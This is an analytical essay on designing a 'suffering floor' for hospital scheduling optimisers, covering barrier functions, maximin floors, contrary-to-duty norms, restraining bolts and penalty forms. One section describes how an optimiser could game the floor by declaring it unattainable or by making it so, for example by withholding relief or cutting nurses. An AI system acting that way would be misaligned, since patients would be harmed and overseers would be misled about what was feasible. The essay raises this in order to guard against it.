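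*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) avoids the long planning problem in another way. It starts from a convex set in which the system can always remain. The barrier measures how much the set would have to be scaled for its edge to pass through the current state. One quadratic program then keeps the system inside the set and brings it back after a breach, and the proof allows for disturbances of limited size. The designer must first find such a set, and some patients' illnesses may not allow one, just as they may not allow the fallback that a backup CBF needs.

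## What should an optimiser do when no policy meets the floor?

An optimiser with a hard constraint discards every policy that breaks the constraint and then picks the best of the rest. If every policy leaves someone below the floor, no policies remain. The constraint doesn't rank the discarded policies, so it can't favour one that leaves someone slightly below the floor for an hour over one that leaves them in agony for a year.

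An infinite penalty has the same defect, because every policy then scores minus infinity. A large finite penalty, applied once if anyone ever falls below the floor, is worse. It lowers every policy's score by the same amount, so the optimiser maximises total welfare as if there were no floor. For example, someone at w = 5 with a trend of −3 and a floor of 0 will fall below the floor even with full relief. The optimiser will relieve that person only if the relief would not add more to total welfare elsewhere.

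Many numerical methods penalise constraint violations and increase the penalty until the violations stop. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, study what happens when violations are unavoidable. For convex problems, in which any local optimum is also a global one, a common method of this kind converges to the "closest feasible problem", which has the same objective but shifts the constraints by the smallest amount that lets some policy meet them. For the person at w = 5, the shifted floor is −1 at steps 3 and 4 and still 0 at every other step.

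However, the optimiser may loosen the wrong constraint. Andrews and colleagues trained a simulated car to imitate drivers who brake when a pedestrian suddenly appears. One constraint capped the car's total acceleration, and the other required it to brake hard enough to stop in time. If the car is going fast and the pedestrian appears late, no action satisfies both.

| | Collision rate |
|---|---|
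| Drivers the car imitated | 18% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Both constraints, equal penalties | 14% |
| Both constraints, pedestrian safety first | 0% |

With equal penalties, the car's policy was a compromise that broke both constraints. A hospital system that penalised breaches of a suffering floor and an overtime limit equally could also break both, without anyone having decided that it should.

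### Is the floor unattainable, or only the barrier?

When a solver finds no permitted action, it may still be possible to stay above the floor. Lin and colleagues call infeasibility intrinsic if no controller can keep the system in the chosen set, and representational if some controller can but the chosen barrier h and rate function α require more than the available actions can achieve. The designer should therefore first check whether the set satisfies Nagumo's boundary condition, and examine the barrier only if it does.

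Their example of representational infeasibility is a quantity x that must stay between −1 and 1. It drifts outwards from the middle, but the drift fades to zero at the edges, where the control can easily hold x. The barrier is h = 1 − x², with α(h) = κh. If the drift has strength 1 and the control at most 1/4, then with κ = 1/4 no action is permitted when x is between about 0.42 and 0.83. Doubling κ fixes this, and so does changing the barrier to 1 − x⁴ with κ = 3/8.

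A patient's illness could have the same effect. Suppose it takes their wellbeing from 10 to 5 and then to 3, where it stays, whatever anyone does. Their wellbeing never falls below the floor of 0. But if h = w, a barrier with γ = 0.2 requires a wellbeing of at least 8 at the next step, which no action can achieve. With γ = 0.5, the barrier allows the whole decline. A system that lowered the floor because it couldn't satisfy the first barrier would give up protection for no reason.

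Lin and colleagues' example of intrinsic infeasibility is an object moving towards a wall too fast to stop. Retuning the barrier cannot prevent the collision. One repair is to shrink the protected set by the stopping distance. The other is to give the system more control, and the invariance authority demand measures how much it needs. In the continuous version of the wellbeing example, protecting everyone above k²/4, half the level required for someone falling at rate k, has a demand of 2, so it needs twice the available relief.

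Shrinking the set doesn't help someone who is already outside it, but more relief might. For the person at w = 5 with a trend of −3, raising the maximum relief per step from 1 to 4/3 would be just enough, because their wellbeing would then go 5, 2, 1/3, 0 and rise again. When no policy meets the floor, the system should therefore report how much more relief is needed to meet it. If nobody can supply that relief in time, the system needs another standard for choosing a policy.

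### Lowering the floor to the highest sustainable level

One replacement is the highest floor that some policy can guarantee from the present state:

M(s) = max over policies of min over i and t of w_i(s_t).

When the original floor is 0, this is the safety value V* from reachability analysis with its sign reversed. At w = 5 with a trend of −3, it is −1. A floor of 0 ruled out every option, but a floor of −1 allows exactly one, which is full relief.

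Economists call this aim maximin, because it maximises the minimum. Doyen and Martinet (2012), in *Maximin, viability and sustainability*, show that we can compute its value by finding the viability kernel for different floors. The kernel shrinks as the floor rises, and M(s) is the highest floor whose kernel still contains s. If there are 101 possible levels, a binary search needs at most seven kernels.

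Martinet (2007), in *Maximizing minimal rights for sustainability*, uses this approach to decide what a society can promise to every future generation. In the model, each generation produces goods from capital and a resource that never renews itself. The promise has two parts, a minimum level of consumption c and a stock x of the resource that nobody may use up. If production is k^α r^β, where k is capital and r is the amount of resource used, and α is greater than β, the highest consumption that every generation can have is

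c⁺ = (1 − β) · ((x₀ − x)(α − β))^(β/(1−β)) · k₀^((α−β)/(1−β)),

where k₀ and x₀ are the initial capital and resource. For instance, let α = 0.6, β = 0.2, k₀ = 100 and x₀ = 40. The society can then guarantee a consumption of 16 if it preserves none of the resource, 13.5 if it preserves half, and 8 if it preserves 94%.

Martinet treats these thresholds as minimal rights, in the spirit of John Rawls's principle that everyone should have the most extensive basic rights that all can share. Each right is limited to what is achievable. Where two rights compete, choosing a point on the frontier requires a separate judgement about their relative importance. The 2018 paper *Viability standards and multi-criteria maximin* shows how to find such a frontier using viability kernels. A suffering floor could need such a frontier too, since stronger sedation may raise the guaranteed minimum comfort but lower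 the guaranteed minimum alertness.

Martinet also notes that the best reachable consumption may be below subsistence. Similarly, the highest sustainable floor for a patient may still be agony, and it would be misleading to say that a system maintaining that floor respects the patient's rights. Maximin can also keep a poor society poor, because it discourages the first generation from saving for its descendants if that generation is the worst off. In the same way, a floor of −2 would rule out the operation on the patient with an abscess.

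A designer should also calculate M for each person where possible. If no policy can keep one patient on a ward above −1, a common floor of −1 would let the optimiser lower everyone else to −1.

The lowered floor should rise again when circumstances improve. In the version of the example where a bad night can lower wellbeing by 1, the highest floor that can be guaranteed for someone at w = 6 with a trend of −3 is −4. After two good nights with full relief, they are at w = 1 with a trend of −1, and the guaranteed floor is −2. If the system kept −4 as its floor, it could now stop improving the trend. Raising the floor to −2 requires it to continue full relief.

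*A characterization of sustainability with indicators* (Martinet, 2011) finds that thresholds chosen in this way are time-inconsistent, so a society may want to revise them later. Such revisions can sustain people's wellbeing or even let it grow. The danger for a suffering floor is that repeated revisions lower it. A simple safeguard is to let each recalculation raise the floor, up to its original level, but lower it only when something outside the system's control has made the previous floor unattainable.

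### Choosing the floor by its cost in welfare

A society might also set the floor below the highest sustainable level because holding it there costs other people too much. Long and Martinet (2016), in *How to Take Rights Seriously*, give each possible floor m a score:

θ · R(m) + (1 − θ) · W(m).

R(m) is the value of guaranteeing the floor m, W(m) is the greatest total welfare possible while holding it, and θ is a weight between 0 and 1. Only floors that some policy can meet are eligible, so there is always at least one to choose from. Raising the floor never increases W, because it only removes options. If θ is high enough, the best floor is the highest one that some policy can meet. Otherwise, it is the point where raising the floor further would reduce welfare by more than the added protection is worth.

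For the person at w = 5, the earlier table of first actions gives lowest points of −1, −4 and −8. Suppose R(m) = m, and using the relief elsewhere adds 5 to total welfare in the second case and 8 in the third. The scores are then:

| Floor | Welfare gained | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.5 | **−0.7** |
| −4 | 5 | 2.3 | **0.5** | −1.3 |
| −8 | 8 | **3.2** | 0 | −3.2 |

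If the gains were ten times as large, for instance because ten times as many people benefited, the best floor would be −8 for all three weights. Keeping it at −1 would require a θ above 0.94.

One could object that a floor is not a right if it gives way whenever keeping it would sacrifice too much welfare. Long and Martinet accept that their criterion gives neither rights nor welfare automatic precedence. They reply that welfare also matters to rights, since a society needs wealth to build the institutions that protect them. Their floor also binds once the society has chosen it, so nobody may trade it away in a particular case. The approach therefore suits a health service deciding where to set a floor before it knows who will be ill. It suits a scheduler much less well when a patient is already declining, because that patient's protection would then depend on how many others could use the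 nurse.

Lowering a floor only when it is impossible to hold avoids only part of this objection, because whether the floor can be held depends on how much relief someone decided to pay for. A third more relief would have kept the person at w = 5 above 0. The hospital may be able to buy more relief, at a high cost, even when the scheduler cannot hold the floor with what it has.

### Keeping the duty after it fails

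Someone who breaks a promise usually owes an apology. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies only once someone has broken another duty. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of commercial contracts, under which a seller who delivers late may have to inform the buyer, pay compensation or replace the goods.

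With a suffering floor, the system's main duty would be to keep everyone at or above 0. If it couldn't, it would have to keep the person as high as it can, alert the staff and bring the person back above the floor. It might choose the same treatment as a system that had lowered its floor to −1, but it would record −1 as a breach, so the hospital would have a reason to apologise, compensate the patient or hire more nurses.

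A fixed secondary floor could fail too. For example, no policy can meet a floor of −3 for someone at w = 2 with a trend of −3, because their wellbeing will reach −4 even with full relief. The series of duties therefore has to end with one that can always be met, such as holding the highest sustainable floor.

Calegari and colleagues explain why standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, cannot express such duties. Their example is a town that forbids dogs but requires a fence around any house with a dog. In standard deontic logic, something is obligatory only if it is true in every ideal world. Ideal worlds contain no dogs and therefore no fences, so a fence can never be obligatory. Expressing the duty requires at least three grades of outcome, with no dog as the best, a dog behind a fence as worse, and a dog without a fence as the worst.

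Linear temporal logic, the usual language for shields, has a related problem. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) analyses two ways to write a main duty and its backup as one formula. Full compliance requires the system to meet every duty, so the main duty never fails and the backup has no effect. Weak compliance lets the system break the main duty as long as it meets the backup, so the main duty generally has no effect. In a classic example, the duties are not to kill and, if one does kill, to kill gently. Weak compliance permits any number of killings, as long as they are gentle. For a suffering floor, it would let an optimiser push a healthy person below 0 at any time, provided that it then gave full relief.

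Neufeld and colleagues tested this on a simulated merchant who collects goods in a forest. The merchant should avoid dangerous areas and, if in one, should hand over the goods to bandits instead of fighting. The only way out of the home area leads through danger. Under full compliance, the merchant cannot leave home. Under weak compliance, the most profitable route passes through both dangerous areas, including one that the merchant could have avoided. (Neufeld and colleagues worked out these routes by hand because the shielding software was not ready.)

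Their alternative, a normative supervisor from earlier work, did produce the intended behaviour. At each step, a theorem prover uses the norms and the current state to work out which actions comply. If none does, it selects a set of "lesser evil" actions, and the agent chooses among these. This solves the problem of the empty list, but the supervisor checks only for immediate violations, so it has the same fault as a one-step check. At w = 5 with a trend of −3, it would permit every action. To enforce a suffering floor, it would have to apply its norms to M(s) instead of wellbeing at the next step.

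### Restraining bolts

Restraining bolts teach an agent norms through its rewards, so it can learn to plan ahead for them. The original version adds a reward whenever the agent satisfies a formula in temporal logic. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) explains that this can lead to procrastination. An agent rewarded for satisfying "stop if a pedestrian is at the crossing" is also rewarded whenever the crossing is empty, so it may delay its task to collect more rewards. Normative restraining bolts penalise violations instead. They can set separate penalties for violating the main duty and its backup duty, so breaking both is worse than breaking one.

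The 2025 version calculates how large the penalties must be for an optimal agent to violate norms as little as possible, starting with the most important. In one test, an agent had to avoid dangerous areas, but reaching a market by a deadline took priority. It entered a dangerous area once, because it had no other way out, and then avoided a second dangerous route that would have earned it more.

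That calculation needed up to 256 GB of memory for two norms in a small environment. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) replaced it with a search over penalty sizes, which made it possible to train neural networks to play *Pac-Man*. In the paper's hardest test, one rule forbids the agent from eating ghosts, and a higher-priority rule requires it to eat one before its score reaches 100. No policy can satisfy both. A backup duty requires the agent to stop for a turn after eating a ghost. The table shows averages for the better of the two learning algorithms, over 20 trained agents that each played 10,000 games.

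| | Without norms | With a restraining bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosts eaten per game | 3.64 | 1.10 |
| Missed deadlines per game | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Failures to stop per game | 3.39 | 0.003 |
| Games won | 85% | 90% |

The agent broke the ban on eating ghosts about once per game, which is roughly the minimum that the deadline requires, and almost always met the backup duty. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to treat a rule as still binding after breaking it. But the results depend on giving the agent a list of game features, such as the ghosts' positions. When agents learned from images of the screen instead, training failed for every set of norms that contained a conflict.

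Restraining bolts don't guarantee a suffering floor, because their penalties are finite and the agent learns by violating norms. Neufeld and colleagues avoid giving the top norm absolute priority, since a car that put avoiding collisions above everything else would never leave the garage.

### When infeasibility benefits the optimiser

Any rule that relaxes the floor when no policy can meet it gives an optimiser an incentive to conclude that none can. One working policy is enough to prove that the floor is attainable, but proving that it is unattainable requires ruling out every policy. A search that runs out of time proves neither, and a faulty barrier function can make an attainable floor look impossible. A component that doesn't share the optimiser's objective should therefore decide whether the floor is attainable. Until that component has proof that no policy can meet the floor, the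 system should act as if one can and give the most effective relief available.

The optimiser could also make the floor unattainable. At w = 6 with a trend of −3, full relief would be just enough to hold a floor of 0. If the optimiser leaves the trend unchanged for one step, the highest sustainable floor falls to −3, and a rule based only on the present state would then accept −3 as the new standard. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as with the merchant under weak compliance, whose most profitable route included an avoidable violation.

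A shield with an accurate model would block that first step. But a system that also sets staff rosters could cause the same problem more slowly, by cutting nurses in a quiet month so that too few remain for the next crisis. So the model must include rosters among the actions the shield checks.

Designers can also measure how much of a fall in the sustainable floor the system caused by comparing M after the action it took with M after the best action it could have taken, under the same outside events. In the example these values are −3 and 0, so the system is responsible for all 3 points. Counting that loss as a breach of the original floor would remove the advantage of making the floor impossible to meet.

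## Whose floor gives way when not all can be kept?

If one nurse can rescue either of two patients but not both, the system must choose which one falls below the floor. Engineers usually handle such cases by penalizing broken constraints, so the form of the penalty determines who falls below the floor.

### Constraints that conflict

Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, separate two reasons why a safety filter may find no permitted action. In a single-constraint failure, every available action violates one particular constraint, even though its barrier is not yet negative. A patient whose pain no drug can control would cause this kind of failure. In a conflict, each constraint has some action that satisfies it, but no action satisfies them all, as when two patients need the same nurse at once.

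Separate barriers cannot rule out conflicts. For example, a robot may be at rest while two others approach from opposite sides. The barrier for each pair relies on the middle robot using its full power to get away from the other robot, so the middle robot may have to accelerate fully to the left and fully to the right at the same time. Wu and colleagues construct a state in which all the pairwise barriers are positive, yet two of the robots come too close whatever all three do.

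Assuming less power stops helping as the number of robots grows. If each barrier counts on a fraction θ of a robot's power, a row of m robots can still have such a conflict whenever θ(m − 1) > 1. With θ = 0.1, that takes 12 robots. Similarly, if each patient's barrier counts on a tenth of one nurse's time, eleven patients are enough for a conflict.

Wu and colleagues simulated warehouses with 8 to 32 robots and people who ignored the robots. With their filter, 20% to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario, included a violation of a minimum distance. All 466 violations they traced began within a second after a conflict between constraints, and none was a single-constraint failure. Only 2% to 3% of all the robots' time steps came that soon after a conflict.

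Some of these conflicts were avoidable. The filter gives each robot a fixed share of the responsibility for every constraint. In 7.6% of the situations that the original team met, at least one robot could not meet its share, but in about a quarter of those, the robots could have satisfied every constraint by choosing their actions jointly. A hospital that gives each ward a fixed staff could have the same problem, so its system should check whether pooling staff would keep everyone above the floor before deciding who falls below it. Planning ahead also helps. When Wu and colleagues trained the robots with the filter running, robots were left with no permitted action 18% to 41% less often.

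### How a penalty divides the shortfall

Suppose a ward of ten people must fall short of the floor by 10 units in total, and the system can choose how to divide the shortfall among them. The table scores three divisions in four ways, with the lowest scores in bold.

| | One person short by 10 | Two people short by 5 | Ten people short by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people below the floor | **1** | 2 | 10 |
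| Total shortfall (linear penalty) | **10** | **10** | **10** |
| Sum of squared shortfalls | 100 | 50 | **10** |
| Worst shortfall | 10 | 5 | **1** |

A system that minimises the number of people below the floor puts all 10 units of shortfall on one person. A squared penalty gives each person 1 unit, as does minimising the worst shortfall. A linear penalty is the same for every split, so an arbitrary detail of the software, such as the order of the patient list, may decide who falls below the floor.

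All four belong to one family. If x_i is person i's shortfall, the system minimises

Σ_i x_i^p.

When the system can't keep everyone above the floor, it can minimize the sum of each person's shortfall raised to a power p. With p close to 0, this sum roughly counts the people below the floor. With p = 1 it is the total shortfall, with p = 2 it is the sum of the squared shortfalls, and as p grows the largest shortfall outweighs all the others. The system concentrates the shortfall on fewer people when p is below 1 and spreads it across more people when p is above 1.

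The linear penalty is no longer the same for every allocation when people respond differently to care. Suppose A and B will each be 6 below the floor without help, and a nurse has six hours. An hour raises A by 2 or B by 1.

| Aim | Hours for A | Hours for B | A's shortfall | B's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total shortfall | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Least sum of squares | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
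| Smallest worst shortfall | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The linear penalty brings A up to the floor first and leaves B, who is harder to help, with the whole shortfall. A system that minimizes the number of people below the floor could do the same, but giving B the remaining three hours would not lower that number, because B would still be below the floor.

In *ElastiQP*, Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues (2026) tested linear and squared penalties for breaking limits on a simulated humanoid robot. They tightened one limit until it conflicted with the others. Their solver, which uses a linear penalty, broke one limit by 2.51. Two solvers with squared penalties broke 28 and 29 limits. The 29 violations added up to 3.10, so most were slight. Morton and colleagues consider this spreading a fault because it breaks limits that were never in conflict. If each limit were a person's floor, though, the linear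 penalty would leave one person with the entire shortfall, while the squared penalty would push 28 others slightly below their floors to reduce that person's shortfall.

A squared penalty can also permit breaches when everyone could stay above the floor, because the penalty for a very small breach is almost zero. If the penalty for a shortfall of x is 1,000x² and each unit of shortfall raises welfare elsewhere by 1, the optimal shortfall is 0.0005. If a thousand times as many people benefit, it rises to 0.5. A linear penalty of 1,000x prevents any avoidable shortfall while the gain is below 1,000 per unit, but doesn't limit the shortfall once the gain exceeds that. A designer can avoid both problems by minimising the shortfall first and considering welfare only among the options that achieve this minimum.

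As with the car that had to brake for a pedestrian, the weights on the constraints determine which one is violated. In another of Morton and colleagues' examples, a robot trapped in a corner by a moving obstacle hits the obstacle if the walls have the larger weight, and crosses a wall if the obstacle has the larger weight. Giving patients unequal weights would rank them in the same way, so nobody should treat the choice of weights as a technical detail.

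### Counting people, adding shortfalls or helping the worst off

Each penalty corresponds to a view about justice. The headcount view is that a society should bring as many people as possible up to the threshold, because what matters is whether they have enough. A society that follows this view can neglect the people who are worst off. With only one dose of a painkiller, it would raise one person from −0.1 to 0 rather than another from −9 to −2.

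Its defenders can reply that partial help is sometimes worthless. Suppose six patients each need three ampoules of an anaesthetic for it to work at all, and there are only 15 ampoules. Equal shares leave all six in agony, whereas giving full doses to five patients relieves those five. But minimising the total shortfall also relieves five, because a partial dose doesn't reduce anyone's shortfall, so the example gives no reason to ignore how far below the threshold people are.

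Someone who wants the least total shortfall holds that a unit of suffering matters equally whoever bears it. One difficulty is that B loses out for being harder to help, as many chronically ill people are. Another is that many trivial shortfalls can outweigh one terrible one. A thousand people who are each 0.01 below the floor have a total shortfall of 10, so the system would help them before helping one person who is 9 below.

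The natural reply is to square the shortfalls, as for one person's breach over time. The one person then counts for 81 and the thousand together for 0.1, so it would take more than 810,000 people with the trivial shortfall to outweigh the one. Squaring answers most of the objection in a hospital, but less of it in a system that serves a whole country.

Giving absolute priority to the worst off removes such trade-offs, but it ignores how many people are affected. It would let a thousand people fall from 0 to −3 to raise one person from −4 to −3.9. A defender can answer that none of the thousand ends up as badly off as that one person, and that nobody experiences the sum of their suffering. This answer is persuasive when the one person is in agony and the others are mildly uncomfortable, but much weaker when everyone's pain is severe and the one person gains only 0.1.

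Economists often refine this view into leximin, which compares the worst-off people first, then the second worst-off, and so on. *Haves and Have-Nots* (2023) shows that leximin satisfies a weak version of a sufficientarian principle. Under this principle, if everyone starts with the same amount and one person's loss makes society worse, a later change for someone else may improve matters but can never make society as good as it was at the start.

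### Absolute priority below the threshold

The views so far say how to compare shortfalls, but not how shortfalls compare with the welfare of people above the floor. Kamaga, Cato and Bossert (2021), in *Critical‐level Sufficientarianism*, study orderings that measure each person's gain or loss from a threshold after transforming wellbeing with a function g. For a fixed group of people and a threshold m, define

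S = Σ [g(m) − g(w_i)] over everyone below m,

E = Σ [g(w_i) − g(m)] over everyone above m.

The outcome with the lower S is better, and if two outcomes have the same S, the one with the higher E is better. The function g rises with wellbeing. With g(w) = w, S is the total shortfall, and a g that flattens as wellbeing rises gives more weight to deeper suffering. A suitable g also reproduces the squared penalty. The headcount view doesn't fit, because g must rise with every improvement in wellbeing, including one that leaves a person below m.

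This ordering keeps much of what a hard floor was meant to achieve, because no amount of welfare above m can justify a larger S. But it can still rank the options when all of them leave someone below the floor.

The ordering is also extreme near the threshold. Suppose one option leaves one person at −0.01 and a million others at 9, and the other leaves everyone at 0. With a threshold of 0, the ordering picks the second. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) reports a related criticism by Cato and Chung, who argue that the best sufficientarian ranking would add an upper threshold. They still prefer a continuous form of utilitarianism, because even that ranking has a jump at the sufficiency threshold.

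A supporter of the ordering can set m at Davies's threshold of tolerability. This makes the priority more plausible but doesn't remove the jump. Measurement error makes a difference of 0.01 meaningless anyway.

Some decisions also affect how many people there will be. The critical level is the wellbeing at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2021) shows that priority for those below a threshold requires a critical level at or above that threshold, provided the critical level is constant and improving someone's life without harming anyone else always counts as better. Adding someone who suffers below the floor therefore never counts as an improvement. This result concerns people who would otherwise not exist. A patient whom a hospital turns away still suffers,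 so a system that controls admissions must keep counting that patient.

### Plans that break the least important rules

Robotics researchers have developed a similar approach for rules of different kinds. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) consider a robot that can't follow all its rules. For example, an autonomous car may need to break the rule about staying in its lane to pass a parked car, but the rule against hitting anyone is more important. Each rule is a formula in linear temporal logic, with a reward that the robot earns if its route satisfies the formula. The planner finds the route with the highest total reward.

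Because the rewards add up, several minor rules can outweigh a major one. If avoiding agony earns 5 and each of three comfort rules earns 2, the planner allows the agony to satisfy all three. Strict priority requires each reward to exceed the sum of all the lesser ones, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. The planner also gives no credit for partial compliance. If each person had a rule "always at or above the floor" with the same reward, the planner would maximise the number of people who never fall below it. If someone was bound to fall below once, the planner would earn nothing for protecting them at any other step.

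Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, designed an agent for unmanned aircraft that ranks its ethical concerns in order of gravity. When it has no ordinary plan left, it asks a planner for new ones, labelled with the concerns that each might violate. It then compares the plans by the gravest concern at risk, and by the number of concerns at risk if the gravest are equally serious. In one scenario, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up on a runway:

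| Route | What the aircraft might hit or damage | Gravest rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Itself, runway lights | 2 |
| Turn right | Itself, a member of staff | 3 |
| Straight on | A manned aircraft | 4 |

The agent turns left. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues later formally verified, in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), that an agent of this kind picks the available plan it believes is most ethical. Like a shield, the agent can still choose badly if its information is wrong, or if the planner never proposes the best route.

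The ranking doesn't reflect how badly a plan violates a concern or distinguish a slight risk from near certainty. A remote chance of hitting the manned aircraft would therefore count as worse than almost certainly hitting the member of staff. For a suffering floor, such an agent would need separate concerns for mild, severe and extreme breaches, and estimates of how likely each one is.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) combines a strict order of rules with a measure of how far and for how long a vehicle breaks each one. In the main example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision comes first, making progress second and staying in the lane third, so the best path leaves the lane, passes the obstacle and returns.

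A familiar weakness of strict order is that a tiny difference on the more important rule outweighs a large difference on the less important one. For example, a plan that violates the two rules by 3.005 and 100 beats one that violates them by 3.006 and 2. Halder and colleagues therefore sort violations into bands and compare the bands. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h can then count the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, while exceeding it by 10 km/h counts as much worse. Bands also let the planner use an ordinary solver, because it can pack all the violations into one binary number with the most important rule in the leading digits.

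The top band has no upper limit, so if it started at 5 units below the floor, wellbeing of −10 and −100 would count the same, and a lower-priority rule could decide between them. A designer would have to add bands for the most extreme suffering, where differences matter most.

If each patient's floor were a separate rule in a strict order, the order would rank the patients, and the one at the top would win every conflict. It would be fairer to rank levels of suffering. The system could first minimise the number of people below −5, then the number below −2, then the number below 0. It would let ten people fall to −1 rather than one fall to −10, and one fall to −4 rather than a thousand fall to −3. Cases near a cutoff would still look arbitrary, since the system would let a thousand people fall to −4.9 rather than one fall to −5.1. When two patients are in exactly the same position, the system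 should draw lots, because a fixed tie-break would sacrifice the same person every time.

### Who approves a deliberate breach?

Halder and colleagues use their planner only after an ordinary planner, and possibly a program that repairs its plans, has failed to satisfy every rule. They say any plan that deliberately breaks a rule should need approval from a safety operator or an automated verification system. If neither approves, the vehicle carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. Their experiments concern the planner and provide no evidence on how well approval works.

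A hospital should require approval too, but it has no equivalent of the fail-safe manoeuvre. If two patients need the same nurse, making the nurse wait for approval may leave both patients below the floor. The designer therefore needs a default that starts at once and that a person can change, such as relieving the patient who would otherwise suffer most.

When a decision can't wait, people have to approve the rule beforehand. They could examine cases such as A and B and choose between the resulting shortfalls, which would be easier to judge than an exponent p. The system should still report each deliberate breach as it happens, naming who fell below the floor and who was kept above it instead. Without these reports, nobody would notice if the same patients kept falling below the floor.

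### What one person's floor costs others

Even when the system can keep every floor, keeping one person's may reduce welfare for everyone else. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured this loss by applying their bound on individual harm, a floor on each person's average welfare, to data on which chatbot answers 2,387 people preferred. Average welfare across the group fell as they raised the floor. The loss came from protecting a small number of people who would otherwise have fallen below their floors. Removing one of these people from the data made everyone else better off.

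The best policy under the floors maximises a weighted sum of welfare in which each person with a binding floor gets an extra weight η. This weight is also the rate at which total welfare falls as that person's floor rises. If η is 3, raising the floor by 0.1 lowers total welfare by about 0.3. If the floors rise in equal steps, each step lowers total welfare by at least as much as the one before.

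In these results, the people who lose out are all at or above their own floors, because the policy keeps everyone there. Under the ordering with S and E, their losses are therefore never a reason to lower the protected person's floor. A utilitarian would disagree if the losses were large enough. This changes when floors conflict, because keeping one person above the floor may then leave another in agony.

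Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe rules that limit how much some people may lose for the benefit of others. One caps how far the average welfare of everyone else may fall below a reference level for the sake of any one person. Adding this cap to the floors could create a new conflict. Another rule lets a person bear a loss if it is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average gain, where γ represents the person's public spirit. At γ = 0.5, a loss of 10 requires an average gain of at least 10. Tiny benefits to millions can't justify the loss under this rule, but large average benefits can, so the rule does not act as a floor.

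Using such estimates to decide whose protection burdens others too much would be risky. When Wojtowicz and colleagues split each person's answers into random halves and estimated everyone's effects on one another from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39. The data also concern preferences between chatbot answers, and nobody has measured how much a floor on severe suffering would burden other people.
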